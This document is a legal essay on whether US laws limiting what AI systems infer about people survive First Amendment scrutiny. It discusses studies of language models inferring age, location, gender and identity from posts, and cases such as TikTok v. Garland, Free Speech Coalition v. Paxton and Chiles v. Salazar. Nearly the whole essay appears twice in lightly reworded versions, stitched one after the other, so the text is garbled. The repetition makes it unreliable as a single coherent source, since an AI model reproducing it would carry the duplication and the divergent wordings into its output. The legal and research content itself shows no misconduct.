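# Can Laws Restricting What AI Systems Infer About People Survive Free Speech Doctrine?

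## Inferences about people and the free speech tests

In privacy law, an inference is a conclusion about a person drawn from data that does not state it. For example, a retailer might infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, or a language model might infer an anonymous writer's home town from remarks about the weather. Companies have used inferences for decades to decide who sees an advertisement or gets a loan, and legislatures in the United States and elsewhere have passed laws limiting parts of the practice. Businesses that challenge these laws in American courts often argue that information is speech, so limiting what a company may conclude about a person or tell others can violate the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech.

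The Free Speech Clause restricts only the government, so a company that chooses to train its AI model not to name strangers in photographs raises no constitutional question. If a law requires the model to refuse, the company can challenge the law in court, and the result depends heavily on which of several tests the judge applies. Some are lenient, and one is nearly impossible for a government to pass. The choice of test depends first on what the law restricts.

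### Four steps from a post to a profile

Suppose someone posts on a public forum under a made-up name. Over two years, the writer complains that the ferry was late again and that clouds have hidden the mountain for a month, mentions trading warehouse shifts to cover a share of the rent, and asks which glucose tablets can be kept in a hot car. A model given all these posts may infer that the writer lives in Seattle, earns little and has diabetes, even though the writer never stated any of this.

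A company that profits from this conclusion goes through four steps, and different laws apply at each. The first is **collection**, when the company copies the posts. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act regulates this step by requiring consent before a company captures a scan of someone's face. The second is **drawing the inference**, when a model produces the profile. Few American laws regulate this step directly. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information, which gives people some rights over a conclusion once a company holds it, but the Act does not forbid the company from drawing it.

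The next step is **use**. *What We Don't Know They Know* (Holder, 2020) distinguishes two common uses: profiling, which groups people with others who look statistically similar, and scoring, which ranks them, for example by how likely they are to buy something or repay a debt. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act is built around use. It applies to companies that supply data about consumers when someone uses that data, or expects to use it, to decide on credit, employment, insurance or housing. The last step is **disclosure**, when the company sells or publishes the profile. The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, for example, forbids video rental businesses to reveal which titles a customer took home, with some exceptions.

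A law aimed at one step can miss the harm done at another. A statute that forbids a clinic to disclose a diagnosis doesn't stop a company from inferring diabetes from purchases of glucose tablets and keeping the result to itself. In *Your Digital Doppelgänger*, a 2026 essay by a law student, Grant traces this gap to lawmakers' decision to build privacy law mostly around the disclosure of a person's own data. An inference was never the person's own data, because the company made it. Grant adds that plaintiffs must show a concrete injury to sue, and an inference that stays on the company's servers and quietly changes what someone sees or pays seldom provides one. Grant does find a hint of a different approach in cases about face scans, where courts have treated the creation of a faceprint (numbers computed from a photo and used to match it with others) as significant even before anyone uses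 it.

### What current models can infer

Research on using language models to profile people began with *Beyond Memorization*, a 2023 paper by Robin Staab and colleagues. According to *SPARC* (2026), a later paper on profiling from speech, Staab's group tested models on 520 real Reddit profiles, hand-labelled for eight attributes, and found that the models could infer personal details without having memorised the text in training.

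A test from September 2026 covers two of the three things that the forum writer gave away. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built a profiling system on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and measured how often it recovered a person's age, education, income, location, occupation, place of birth, relationship status and sex. It succeeded on 86.7% of 700 labelled attributes from 269 synthetic users, whose posts language models had written from invented biographies. Two simpler systems did slightly better. On 208 real Reddit users with 93,591 comments in total, their system recovered age 80.8% of the time and sex 88.5% of the time. The researchers tested no other attributes on the real users because consistent labels weren't available, so the evidence on income and location comes only from the synthetic users. The scoring was also generous, since an age range that contained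 the true age counted as a success, and so did a correct region in place of a city.

For a typical prediction about a real user, the posts the system cited as evidence made up about 3% of the person's history. When Khan and colleagues gave a model only those posts, it still recovered the attribute 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of randomly chosen posts. Much of the signal came from a few harmless-looking remarks, which a statute that protects a list of sensitive data fields at the point of collection would probably not cover.

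Deleting what people reveal about themselves does not solve the problem either. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories, age brackets, genders and countries of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages in which users described themselves and asked an openly available model to guess the three attributes from the rest. They scored the guesses by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of each group's members and wrongly includes fewer other people. The model reached 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, and the first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender.

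Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four stereotypes behind its errors. The model assumed that people who discussed technical topics were men, that technically skilled people were Westerners, that fluent English speakers were American, and that people with contemporary interests were young. It misidentified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Lawmakers writing an inference law therefore have to consider both the people a model classifies correctly and those it mislabels, and a company may act on both kinds of guess with equal confidence.

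Neither study tested inferences about health. The best-known example is older and comes from shopping data. Holder retells how a father in Minnesota complained to the retail chain Target for sending his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes. He later apologised because she was pregnant. Target's program had inferred this from her purchases of some of about 25 products associated with pregnancy. The story is anecdotal evidence, with no count of the women who got the coupons but were not pregnant.

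Models can also attach a name to the profile. This is called identification, and it can start from a face, voice, text or record. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers and gave the remaining descriptions to AI agents with web access. The agents named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest, at a cost of one to four dollars a profile. As the researchers acknowledge, people who have published their names are easier to find than people who hide, so 67% probably overstates the success rate for people who try to stay anonymous.

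A second test is closer to real conditions. Anthropic, an AI company, had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists, and Lermen and colleagues ran their agents on 33 of them. The agents identified nine scientists and misidentified two, according to the researchers' own manual check. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had earlier linked six of 24 such interviews to particular scientific works.

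According to Lermen and colleagues, the main change is cost. A skilled investigator with hours to spare could follow the same clues. That point alarms privacy advocates, but it also helps companies in court. The inferences often draw on publicly available information, which many privacy statutes exempt, and a company can reasonably ask why the law should forbid a machine to draw a conclusion that a private detective may draw from the same page.

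### Speech or conduct

A US court hearing a free speech challenge to a law usually begins by asking whether the law restricts speech at all. If the law restricts only conduct, the court applies **rational-basis review**, which most laws pass because they need only be reasonably related to a legitimate government aim.

Some conduct also carries a message. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card in front of a crowd in Boston to protest against the Vietnam War, and the government prosecuted him under a law against destroying such cards. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) and laid down a four-part test for laws that regulate conduct and burden expression along the way:

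1. The law must fall within the government's constitutional power.
2. It must further an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest must have nothing to do with suppressing expression.
4. The law must restrict expression no more than furthering the interest requires.

Later decisions relaxed the fourth part, so that the government need not choose the least restrictive option available.

The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) limits governments' ability to avoid free speech scrutiny by labelling the activity they regulate "conduct". Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to practise "conversion therapy" on minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, sued. The lower courts held that the state was regulating professional treatment and applied rational-basis review. The Supreme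 Court disagreed by eight votes to one. It held that a law that mostly regulates conduct still regulates speech when applied to someone who only speaks, whatever the state calls the activity.

Under that approach, refusing someone a loan is conduct, even if the refusal is based on a conclusion about the person. Selling that conclusion to a stranger looks like speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a dispute over prescription records, the Supreme Court treated creating and disseminating information as speech. Collection is harder to classify, because copying a file or scanning a face is a physical or technical act, but people who cannot gather information have less to speak about.

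Drawing the inference is the most contested step. A company can argue that scientists and reporters also study facts, reach conclusions and write them down, and that a ban on reaching conclusions comes close to a ban on thought. A state can answer that a number in a database expresses nothing to anyone if no human reads it and its only effect is to raise a price. *Chiles* helps the company against a state that argues only that data processing is conduct. It helps less against the stronger argument that an unread score expresses nothing, because the case concerned a conversation with another person, which the Court called perhaps the most typical form of protected speech.

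Judges who agree that a law targets conduct and burdens speech only incidentally still disagree about which test to apply. The US Congressional Research Service's briefing *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) describes rulings by two federal appeals courts on the same day in August 2025. One applied intermediate scrutiny (the middle test, which O'Brien's case helped to create) to a ban on referring minors for gender transition procedures. The other applied rational-basis review to a licensing law for online auctioneers. A court that classes a privacy law as a rule about conduct could apply either test.

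### Content, commerce and compulsion

If the law restricts speech, the judge asks whether it is **content-based**. A law is content-based if its text applies to speech because of the topic or message. A law with neutral text is also content-based if the government can justify it only by reference to what the speech communicates, or adopted it because it disagreed with the message. For example, a limit on the volume of all loudspeakers is neutral, but a limit on loudspeakers that discuss elections is content-based.

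Content-based laws face **strict scrutiny**. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to that interest, and that no less restrictive means would work. Content-based laws rarely survive this test, and those that favour one opinion over another on the same subject are even less likely to. The government may restrict a few long-established categories of speech, such as fraud, defamation and obscenity, because of their content without automatically facing strict scrutiny.

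A privacy statute that forbids companies to infer or reveal a person's health, but not their taste in music, singles out a subject, and a challenger will call it content-based on its face. Lawmakers single out health because inferring or revealing it can hurt people, but that sensible focus also exposes the statute to the strictest free speech test. A law that covers all personal data alike avoids some of this difficulty but burdens far more activity.

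**Commercial speech** gets less protection. The phrase covers speech that proposes a transaction, or that mainly serves the economic interests of the speaker and the audience. The test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which New York's regulator had banned advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. A judge goes through four parts:

1. The speech must concern lawful activity and must not mislead, or the First Amendment does not protect it as commercial speech.
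2. The government must have a substantial interest.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary. The Court has since read this as a reasonable fit between means and end.

The regulator in *Central Hudson* lost on the fourth part of the test because a narrower rule could have served its interest in saving energy. An advertisement for a list of people with diabetes is plainly commercial speech. The list itself is harder to classify because it is the product being sold and doesn't propose a transaction. A seller will want a court to treat the list like a newspaper or a reference book, which is fully protected even though it is sold for money.

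The judge may also have to ask whether the law **compels speech** by making someone state what they would rather not. Courts generally treat such laws as content-based, because a required message changes what the speaker communicates, but they apply a more lenient test to some disclosures required of businesses. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), Ohio faulted a lawyer for advertising that clients who lost would owe no fees without adding that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court sided with the state on that point. Under **Zauderer review**, a government may require a business to include purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own goods or services if the requirement reasonably relates to the government's interest, such as preventing deception, and does not unduly burden the business's speech.

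The exception has limits. As the Supreme Court recalled in *Chiles*, it refused in 2018 to let California make pregnancy clinics recite the state's message to their clients. A rule requiring a data broker (a company that gathers and sells information about people it has no direct dealings with) to list the kinds of data it sells easily qualifies for Zauderer review. If the rule made the broker describe its products as dangerous, the disclosure would no longer be uncontroversial and the lenient test might not apply.

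### Intermediate scrutiny since 2025

**Intermediate scrutiny** falls between the two extremes and is the usual test for content-neutral laws that burden speech. The government must show that the law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court decided two cases under this test in 2025, and governments won both.

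The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the closer of the two to privacy law. Congress had made it unlawful to distribute or maintain the video app TikTok in the United States unless its parent company ByteDance, which operates in China, gave up control. TikTok, ByteDance and some of the app's users sued. The Court said it was not clear that the law directly regulated expression, since a rule about who may own a company is an unusual kind of speech restriction. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied.

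The Supreme Court then found the law content-neutral. The law targeted a foreign adversary's control of the app, not any topic or opinion on it. The government's justification was to stop China from collecting sensitive data about 170 million American users, which the Court held was unrelated to what anyone said in a video. The law then passed intermediate scrutiny fairly easily. TikTok argued that China had better ways to gather intelligence and was unlikely to demand the data, but the Court deferred to Congress's prediction. The challengers objected that the law spared other apps that collect as much data, and the Court answered that a government need not address every part of a problem at once. They also proposed milder measures, but the Court gave Congress latitude to choose. The government also feared that China would covertly manipulate the app's feed, which looks more like a concern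 about content. The Court avoided that issue by finding that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone.

The ruling encouraged privacy advocates. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that legislatures may now single out an industry for reasons unrelated to its message, and that judges may not strike down a content-neutral privacy law merely because they would have preferred some other means. This reading of the doctrine is sound, but it is less certain how much it helps a state that wants to regulate inferences, for two reasons.

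TikTok v. Garland may not protect a law on inferences, for two reasons. First, the Supreme Court stressed "the inherent narrowness of our holding" and remarked that collecting and analysing data is common practice. Much of its deference rested on national security and on TikTok's exposure to a foreign government, and a state regulating a marketing company in Ohio can claim neither. Second, preventing collection is a content-neutral aim because the harm does not depend on any message. When a company infers from someone's forum posts that they have diabetes, much of the harm lies in what the recipient learns from that conclusion. A challenger can therefore argue that the state cannot justify its law without referring to content. The state's best reply is that the harm comes from the power the profile gives others over the person, such as the power to charge a higher premium or refuse a job.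 That reply is stronger for a law about use than for one about disclosure.

The second case shows how much the choice of test matters, because three courts judged one law by three standards. Texas requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. A trade association for the pornography industry and several companies sued, arguing that the check burdens adults, who have a right to see the material. The district court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because filtering software on children's devices would restrict less speech. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and let the law stand. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six Supreme Court justices applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

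The Supreme Court reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for minors, and that this power includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age. In its view, adults have a right to the material but no right to avoid the check, so the burden on them is incidental to regulating something the First Amendment does not protect. Under intermediate scrutiny, it no longer mattered that filtering software might work as well. The Court declined to apply strict scrutiny because that test works only if laws almost always fail it, which makes it a poor fit for laws that people have long accepted as legitimate.

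Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, thought the burden was far from incidental, since the amount of sexual speech on a website triggers the law. She also objected on privacy grounds that adults who must give a website their identification and reveal their viewing habits may reasonably fear that the operator will sell the information or lose it to hackers, and may stay away. In this case privacy supported the free speech argument, although people sometimes describe the two as natural opponents.

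CRS suggests that *Paxton*, read broadly, may apply beyond pornography, so that a law aimed at unprotected activity gets intermediate scrutiny even if its text refers to content. Judges would then have to decide what a law mainly aims at, and the Court gave them little guidance. A state defending an inference law could argue that the law targets an unprotected wrong, perhaps an invasion of privacy or an act of discrimination, and that any burden on a company's speech is incidental.

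I doubt that privacy alone can support that argument after *Chiles*, which held that the exceptions to ordinary First Amendment rules are few and have long histories, and that a state cannot combine several narrow traditions into a new, broader one. Texas could point to obscenity laws from the 1800s, but no comparable tradition forbids people to draw conclusions from public facts. Preventing discrimination is a more promising justification. According to the Supreme Court, a law may restrict speech incidentally when the speech is closely tied to conduct that is separately unlawful. If a lender may not refuse a loan because of a borrower's religion, a rule against inferring the borrower's religion for that purpose follows from the existing ban.

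## Inferences about people and the free speech tests

In privacy law, an inference is a conclusion about a person drawn from data that does not state it. For example, a retailer might guess from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, or a language model might guess an anonymous writer's home town from remarks about the weather. Companies have used inferences for decades to decide who sees an advertisement or gets a loan, and legislatures in the United States and elsewhere have passed laws limiting parts of the practice. Businesses that challenge these laws in American courts often argue that information is speech, and that limits on what a company may infer about a person, or pass on to others, can therefore violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

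The Free Speech Clause restricts only the government, so a company may train its AI model to refuse to name a stranger in a photograph without raising a constitutional question. If a statute requires the refusal, the company can challenge it in court, and the result depends heavily on which of several tests the judge applies. Some tests are lenient, and one is nearly impossible for a government to pass. The choice of test depends first on what the law restricts.

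### Four steps from a post to a profile

Suppose someone posts on a public forum under a made-up name. Over two years, the writer complains that the ferry was late again and that clouds have hidden the mountain for a month, mentions trading warehouse shifts to cover a share of the rent, and asks which glucose tablets can be kept in a hot car. A model that processes these posts together may infer that the writer lives in Seattle, earns little and has diabetes, though the writer never stated any of this.

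A company that profits from this conclusion goes through four steps, and different laws apply at each. The first is collection, when the company copies the posts. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act regulates collection by requiring a company to get consent before it captures a scan of someone's face. The second step is inference, when the company has a model produce the profile. Few American laws regulate this step directly. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information, which gives people some rights over a conclusion once a company holds it, but it does not forbid the company to draw the conclusion.

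The next stage is use. *What We Don't Know They Know* (Holder, 2020) distinguishes two common uses: profiling, which groups people with others who look statistically similar, and scoring, which ranks them, for example by how likely they are to buy something. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to companies that supply data about consumers when someone uses that data, or expects to use it, to decide on credit, employment, insurance or housing. The last stage is disclosure, when the company sells or publishes the profile. The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, for example, forbids video rental businesses from revealing which titles a customer took home, with some exceptions.

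A law aimed at one step can miss harm that arises at another. A statute that forbids a clinic to disclose a diagnosis does not stop a company from inferring diabetes from purchases of glucose tablets and keeping the result to itself. *Your Digital Doppelgänger*, a 2026 essay by Grant, a law student, traces this gap to how lawmakers built privacy law, mostly around the disclosure of a person's own data. An inference doesn't fit that model because the company creates it. Grant adds that plaintiffs must show a concrete injury to sue, and a conclusion that stays on the company's servers and quietly changes what someone sees seldom supplies one. Grant finds a hint of a different approach in cases about faceprints, the sets of numbers that software computes from a photo of a face to match it with other photos. Courts in those cases have treated making the faceprint as significant even before anyone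 uses it.

### What current models can infer

Research on using language models to profile people began with *Beyond Memorization*, a 2023 paper by Robin Staab and colleagues. According to *SPARC* (2026), a later paper on profiling from speech, Staab's group tested models on 520 real Reddit profiles hand-labelled for eight attributes and found that the models could infer personal details without having memorised the text in training.

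A test from September 2026 covers two of the three things that the forum writer gave away. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built a profiling system on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and measured how often it recovered a person's age, education, income, location, occupation, place of birth, relationship status and sex. It succeeded on 86.7% of 700 labelled attributes from 269 users, and two simpler systems did slightly better. Those users were synthetic, with posts that language models wrote from invented biographies. On 208 real Reddit users with 93,591 comments in total, the system recovered age 80.8% of the time and sex 88.5%. The researchers tested no other attributes on the real users because they lacked consistent labels, so the evidence on income and location comes from synthetic users. The scoring was also generous, since an age range that contained the true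 age counted as a success, and so could a correct region in place of a city.

For a typical prediction about a real user, the posts the system cited as evidence made up about 3% of the person's history. When Khan and colleagues gave a model only those posts, it still recovered the attribute 51.9% of the time, against 7.5% for the same number of posts picked at random. Much of the signal came from a few harmless-looking remarks, which a statute that protects a list of sensitive data fields when data is collected would probably not cover.

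Deleting what people reveal about themselves does not prevent these inferences either. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each user's age bracket, gender and country. They removed the messages in which users described themselves and asked an openly available model to guess the three attributes from the rest. The model's weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the model finds more of each group's members and wrongly includes fewer other people, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender.

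Zaman and Garimella found a pattern in the model's errors. They examined 600 of its explanations and identified four stereotypes: it associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with young people. The model mistook half of the women for men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. An inference law therefore has to protect both the people a model labels correctly and those it mislabels, and a company may act on either guess with equal confidence.

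Neither study tested inferences about health. The best-known example of these is older and comes from shopping data. Holder retells the story of a Minnesota father who complained to the retailer Target because it had sent his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes. He later apologised because she was pregnant, which Target's program had inferred from her purchases among about 25 products associated with pregnancy. The story is anecdotal evidence and includes no count of the women who got the coupons but were not pregnant.

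Models can also identify the person behind a profile. Identification means linking a face, voice, text or record to a named person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers and gave the remaining description to AI agents with web access. The agents named 226 people correctly (67%), named 25 incorrectly and declined to guess at the rest, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. The researchers acknowledge that people who once published their own names are easier to find than people who hide, so 67% probably overstates the success rate against a careful writer.

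Their second test is closer to real conditions. Anthropic, an AI company, had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists, and Lermen and colleagues ran their agents on 33 of them. The agents identified nine scientists and got two wrong, according to the researchers' manual check. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had earlier linked six of 24 such interviews to particular scientific works.

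According to Lermen and colleagues, AI has mainly lowered the cost of these inferences. A skilled investigator with hours to spare could follow the same clues. That point alarms privacy advocates, but it also helps companies in court. The inferences often draw on publicly available information, which many privacy statutes exempt, and a company can reasonably ask why the law should forbid a machine to conclude what a private detective may conclude from the same page.

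### Speech or conduct

A US court hearing a free speech challenge usually asks first whether the law restricts speech at all. If it restricts only conduct, the court applies rational-basis review, which requires only that the law reasonably relate to a legitimate aim, and most laws pass.

Some conduct also carries a message. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card in front of a crowd in Boston to protest against the Vietnam War, and the government prosecuted him under a law against destroying such cards. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) and laid down a four-part test for laws that regulate conduct and burden expression along the way:

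1. The law must fall within the government's constitutional power.
2. It must further an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest must have nothing to do with suppressing expression.
4. The law must restrict expression no more than furthering the interest requires.

Later decisions relaxed the fourth part, so that the government need not choose the least restrictive option available.

Governments have an incentive to label what they regulate as conduct, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) limits the legal effect of that label. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to practise "conversion therapy", attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, on minors. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, sued. The lower courts held that the state was regulating professional treatment and applied rational-basis review.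 The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one, holding that a law that mostly regulates conduct still regulates speech when the challenger only speaks, whatever the state calls the activity.

The four steps fare differently under that approach. Refusing someone a loan is conduct, even if the refusal is based on a conclusion about the person. Selling that conclusion to a stranger looks like speech, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a dispute over prescription records, the Supreme Court treated the creation and dissemination of information as speech. Collection is harder to classify because copying a file or scanning a face is a technical act, but people who cannot gather information have less to speak about.

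Drawing the inference is the most contested step. A company can argue that scientists and reporters also study facts, reach conclusions and write them down, and that a ban on reaching conclusions comes close to a ban on thought. A state can answer that a number in a database expresses nothing to anyone if no human reads it and all it does is raise a price. *Chiles* helps the company against a state that argues only that data processing is conduct. It helps less against the argument about the unread number, because Chiles was talking with another person, which the Court regarded as the most typical kind of protected speech, and a score that nobody reads is very different from a conversation.

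Even when judges agree that a law targets conduct and burdens speech only incidentally, they disagree about which test to apply. *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing, cites two federal appeals court rulings from the same day in August 2025. One court applied intermediate scrutiny, a middle test similar to the one in O'Brien's case, to a state law that bars health workers from providing certain gender transition procedures to minors or referring them for such procedures. The other applied rational-basis review to a licensing law for online auctioneers. A court that treats a privacy law as a regulation of conduct could apply either test.

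### Content, commerce and compulsion

If the law does restrict speech, the judge asks whether it is content-based. A law is content-based if its text applies to speech because of the topic or message. A law with neutral text is also content-based if the government can justify it only by reference to what the speech communicates, or adopted it because it disagreed with the message. For example, a limit on loudspeakers that discuss elections is content-based, while a volume limit on all loudspeakers is neutral.

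Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to that interest, and is the least restrictive means of achieving it. Governments rarely succeed, and laws that favour one opinion over another on the same subject are even less likely to survive. However, government may restrict a few long-established categories of speech, such as fraud, defamation and obscenity, because of their content without automatically facing strict scrutiny.

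A privacy statute that forbids companies to infer or reveal a person's health, but not their taste in music, singles out a subject, so a challenger will call it content-based on its face. Lawmakers have a sensible reason to single out health, since inferring or revealing it can hurt people, but that choice exposes the statute to the strictest test. A law that covers all personal data alike avoids some of this difficulty but burdens far more activity.

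Commercial speech gets less protection. The phrase covers speech that proposes a transaction, or that mainly serves the economic interests of the speaker and the audience. The test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which New York's regulator had banned advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. A judge goes through four parts:

1. The speech must concern lawful activity and must not mislead; otherwise the government may ban it.
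2. The government must have a substantial interest.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary. The Court has since read this as a reasonable fit between means and end.

The regulator lost on the fourth part of the test because a narrower rule could have served its interest in saving energy. An advertisement for a list of people with diabetes is clearly commercial speech. The list itself is harder to classify, because it is the product being sold and doesn't propose a transaction. Sellers will want courts to treat such lists like newspapers or reference books, which receive full protection even though they are sold.

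The judge may also have to ask whether the law compels speech by making someone say what they would rather not. Courts generally treat such laws as content-based, because a required message changes what the speaker communicates, but they review some disclosure requirements for businesses more leniently. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer for advertising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees without adding that they might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own goods or services. The requirement must reasonably relate to the government's interest, such as preventing deception, and must not unduly burden the business's own speech.

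The exception has limits. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court recalled that in 2018 it had refused to let California make pregnancy clinics recite the state's message to their clients. *Zauderer* review comfortably covers a rule requiring data brokers (companies that gather and sell information about people they don't deal with directly) to list the kinds of data they sell. If the rule made brokers call their own products dangerous, they would dispute the description, and the lenient test might not apply.

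### Intermediate scrutiny since 2025

Intermediate scrutiny is the usual test for content-neutral laws that burden speech. The government must show that the law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and that it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied this test in two cases decided in 2025, and the government won both.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the closer of the two to privacy law. Congress had made it unlawful to distribute or maintain TikTok, the video app, in the United States unless its parent company ByteDance, which has operations in China, gave up control. TikTok, ByteDance and some of the app's users sued. The Court found it unclear whether the law directly regulated expression, because a rule about who may control a company is an unusual kind of speech restriction. It assumed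 without deciding that the First Amendment applied.

The Supreme Court then found the law content-neutral. The law targeted a foreign adversary's control of the app, not any topic or opinion on it, and the government's aim of stopping China from collecting sensitive data about 170 million American users was unrelated to what anyone said in a video. TikTok objected that China had better ways to gather intelligence and was unlikely to demand the data, but the Court deferred to Congress's prediction. The challengers also complained that the law spared other apps that could collect as much data, and the Court replied that a government need not address every part of a problem at once. When they proposed other measures, the Court gave Congress latitude to choose. The government also feared that China would covertly manipulate the app's feed, which looks more like a concern about content. The Court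 avoided that issue by finding that Congress would have passed the law on the data-collection grounds alone.

This ruling encouraged privacy advocates. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that a legislature may now single out an industry for reasons unrelated to its message, and that judges may not strike down a content-neutral privacy law merely because they would have preferred some other means. This reading of the doctrine is sound, but it is less certain how much it helps a state that wants to regulate inferences.

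In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court stressed "the inherent narrowness of our holding" and noted that collecting and analysing data is common practice. Much of its deference rested on national security and on TikTok's exposure to a foreign government, and a state regulating a marketing company in Ohio can claim neither. The state's interest may also be harder to separate from content. Preventing data collection is a content-neutral aim because the harm does not depend on any message. When a company infers that a forum writer has diabetes, however, much of the harm comes from what recipients learn from that conclusion. A challenger can therefore argue that the state cannot justify its law without reference to content. The state's best reply is that the harm comes from the power the profile gives others over the writer, such as the power to charge a higher premium or withhold a job offer.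 That reply is stronger for a law restricting use than for one restricting disclosure.

The other 2025 case shows how much the choice of test matters, because three courts judged one law by three standards. Texas requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. A pornography industry trade association, several companies and a performer sued, arguing that the check burdens adults, who have a right to see the material. The district court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because filtering software on children's devices would restrict less speech. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and let the law stand. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six Supreme Court justices applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it.

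The majority reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for minors, and that this power includes ordinary means of enforcement, such as requiring proof of age. Adults have a right to see the material, but not to avoid the age check, so the burden on them is incidental to regulating something the First Amendment does not protect. The law therefore faced intermediate scrutiny, under which it did not matter that filtering software might work as well. The Supreme Court also reasoned that strict scrutiny works only if it almost always strikes down the laws it is applied to, which makes it a poor fit for laws that people have long accepted as legitimate.

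Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, thought the law's burden on speech was far from incidental, because the amount of sexual speech on a website determines whether the law applies. She also objected on privacy grounds that adults who must hand over identification and reveal their viewing habits may fear that the website's operator will sell the information or lose it to hackers, and may stay away. Privacy was therefore an argument for protecting speech in this case, though some people describe the two as natural opponents.

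According to CRS, *Paxton* could matter beyond pornography. Read broadly, it may mean that a law aimed at unprotected speech gets intermediate scrutiny even if its text refers to content. Judges would then have to decide what a law mainly aims at, and it is unclear what evidence they should use. A state defending an inference law could argue that the law targets an unprotected wrong, perhaps an invasion of privacy or an act of discrimination, and burdens a company's speech only as a side effect.

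After *Chiles*, privacy alone will probably not be enough to support that argument. The Court held that the exceptions to ordinary First Amendment rules are few and have long histories, and that a state cannot combine several narrow traditions into a new, broader one. Texas could point to obscenity laws from the 1800s, but a state would struggle to find a comparable tradition of forbidding people to draw conclusions from public facts. An argument based on preventing discrimination is more promising. According to the Supreme Court, a law may restrict speech incidentally when the speech is closely tied to conduct that is separately unlawful. If a lender may not refuse a loan because of a borrower's religion, a rule against inferring the borrower's religion in order to refuse the loan follows from that existing ban.

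### Facial and as-applied challenges

Whether a law survives also depends on the form of the lawsuit. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff attacks the law as a whole and asks the court to block it for everyone. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a plaintiff bringing a facial challenge on free speech grounds must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff attacks the law only as it applies to their own situation, and a win leaves the rest of the law in force.

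*Paxton* was a facial challenge. Chiles brought an as-applied challenge, suing only over her own talk therapy and conceding that Colorado could ban physical techniques. TikTok's challenge was also as-applied, which affected the outcome. The challengers argued that the statute drew a content-based distinction by excluding apps devoted mainly to product or travel reviews. The Supreme Court declined to consider that argument because the exclusion belonged to a general part of the statute and had no bearing on the clause that named TikTok.

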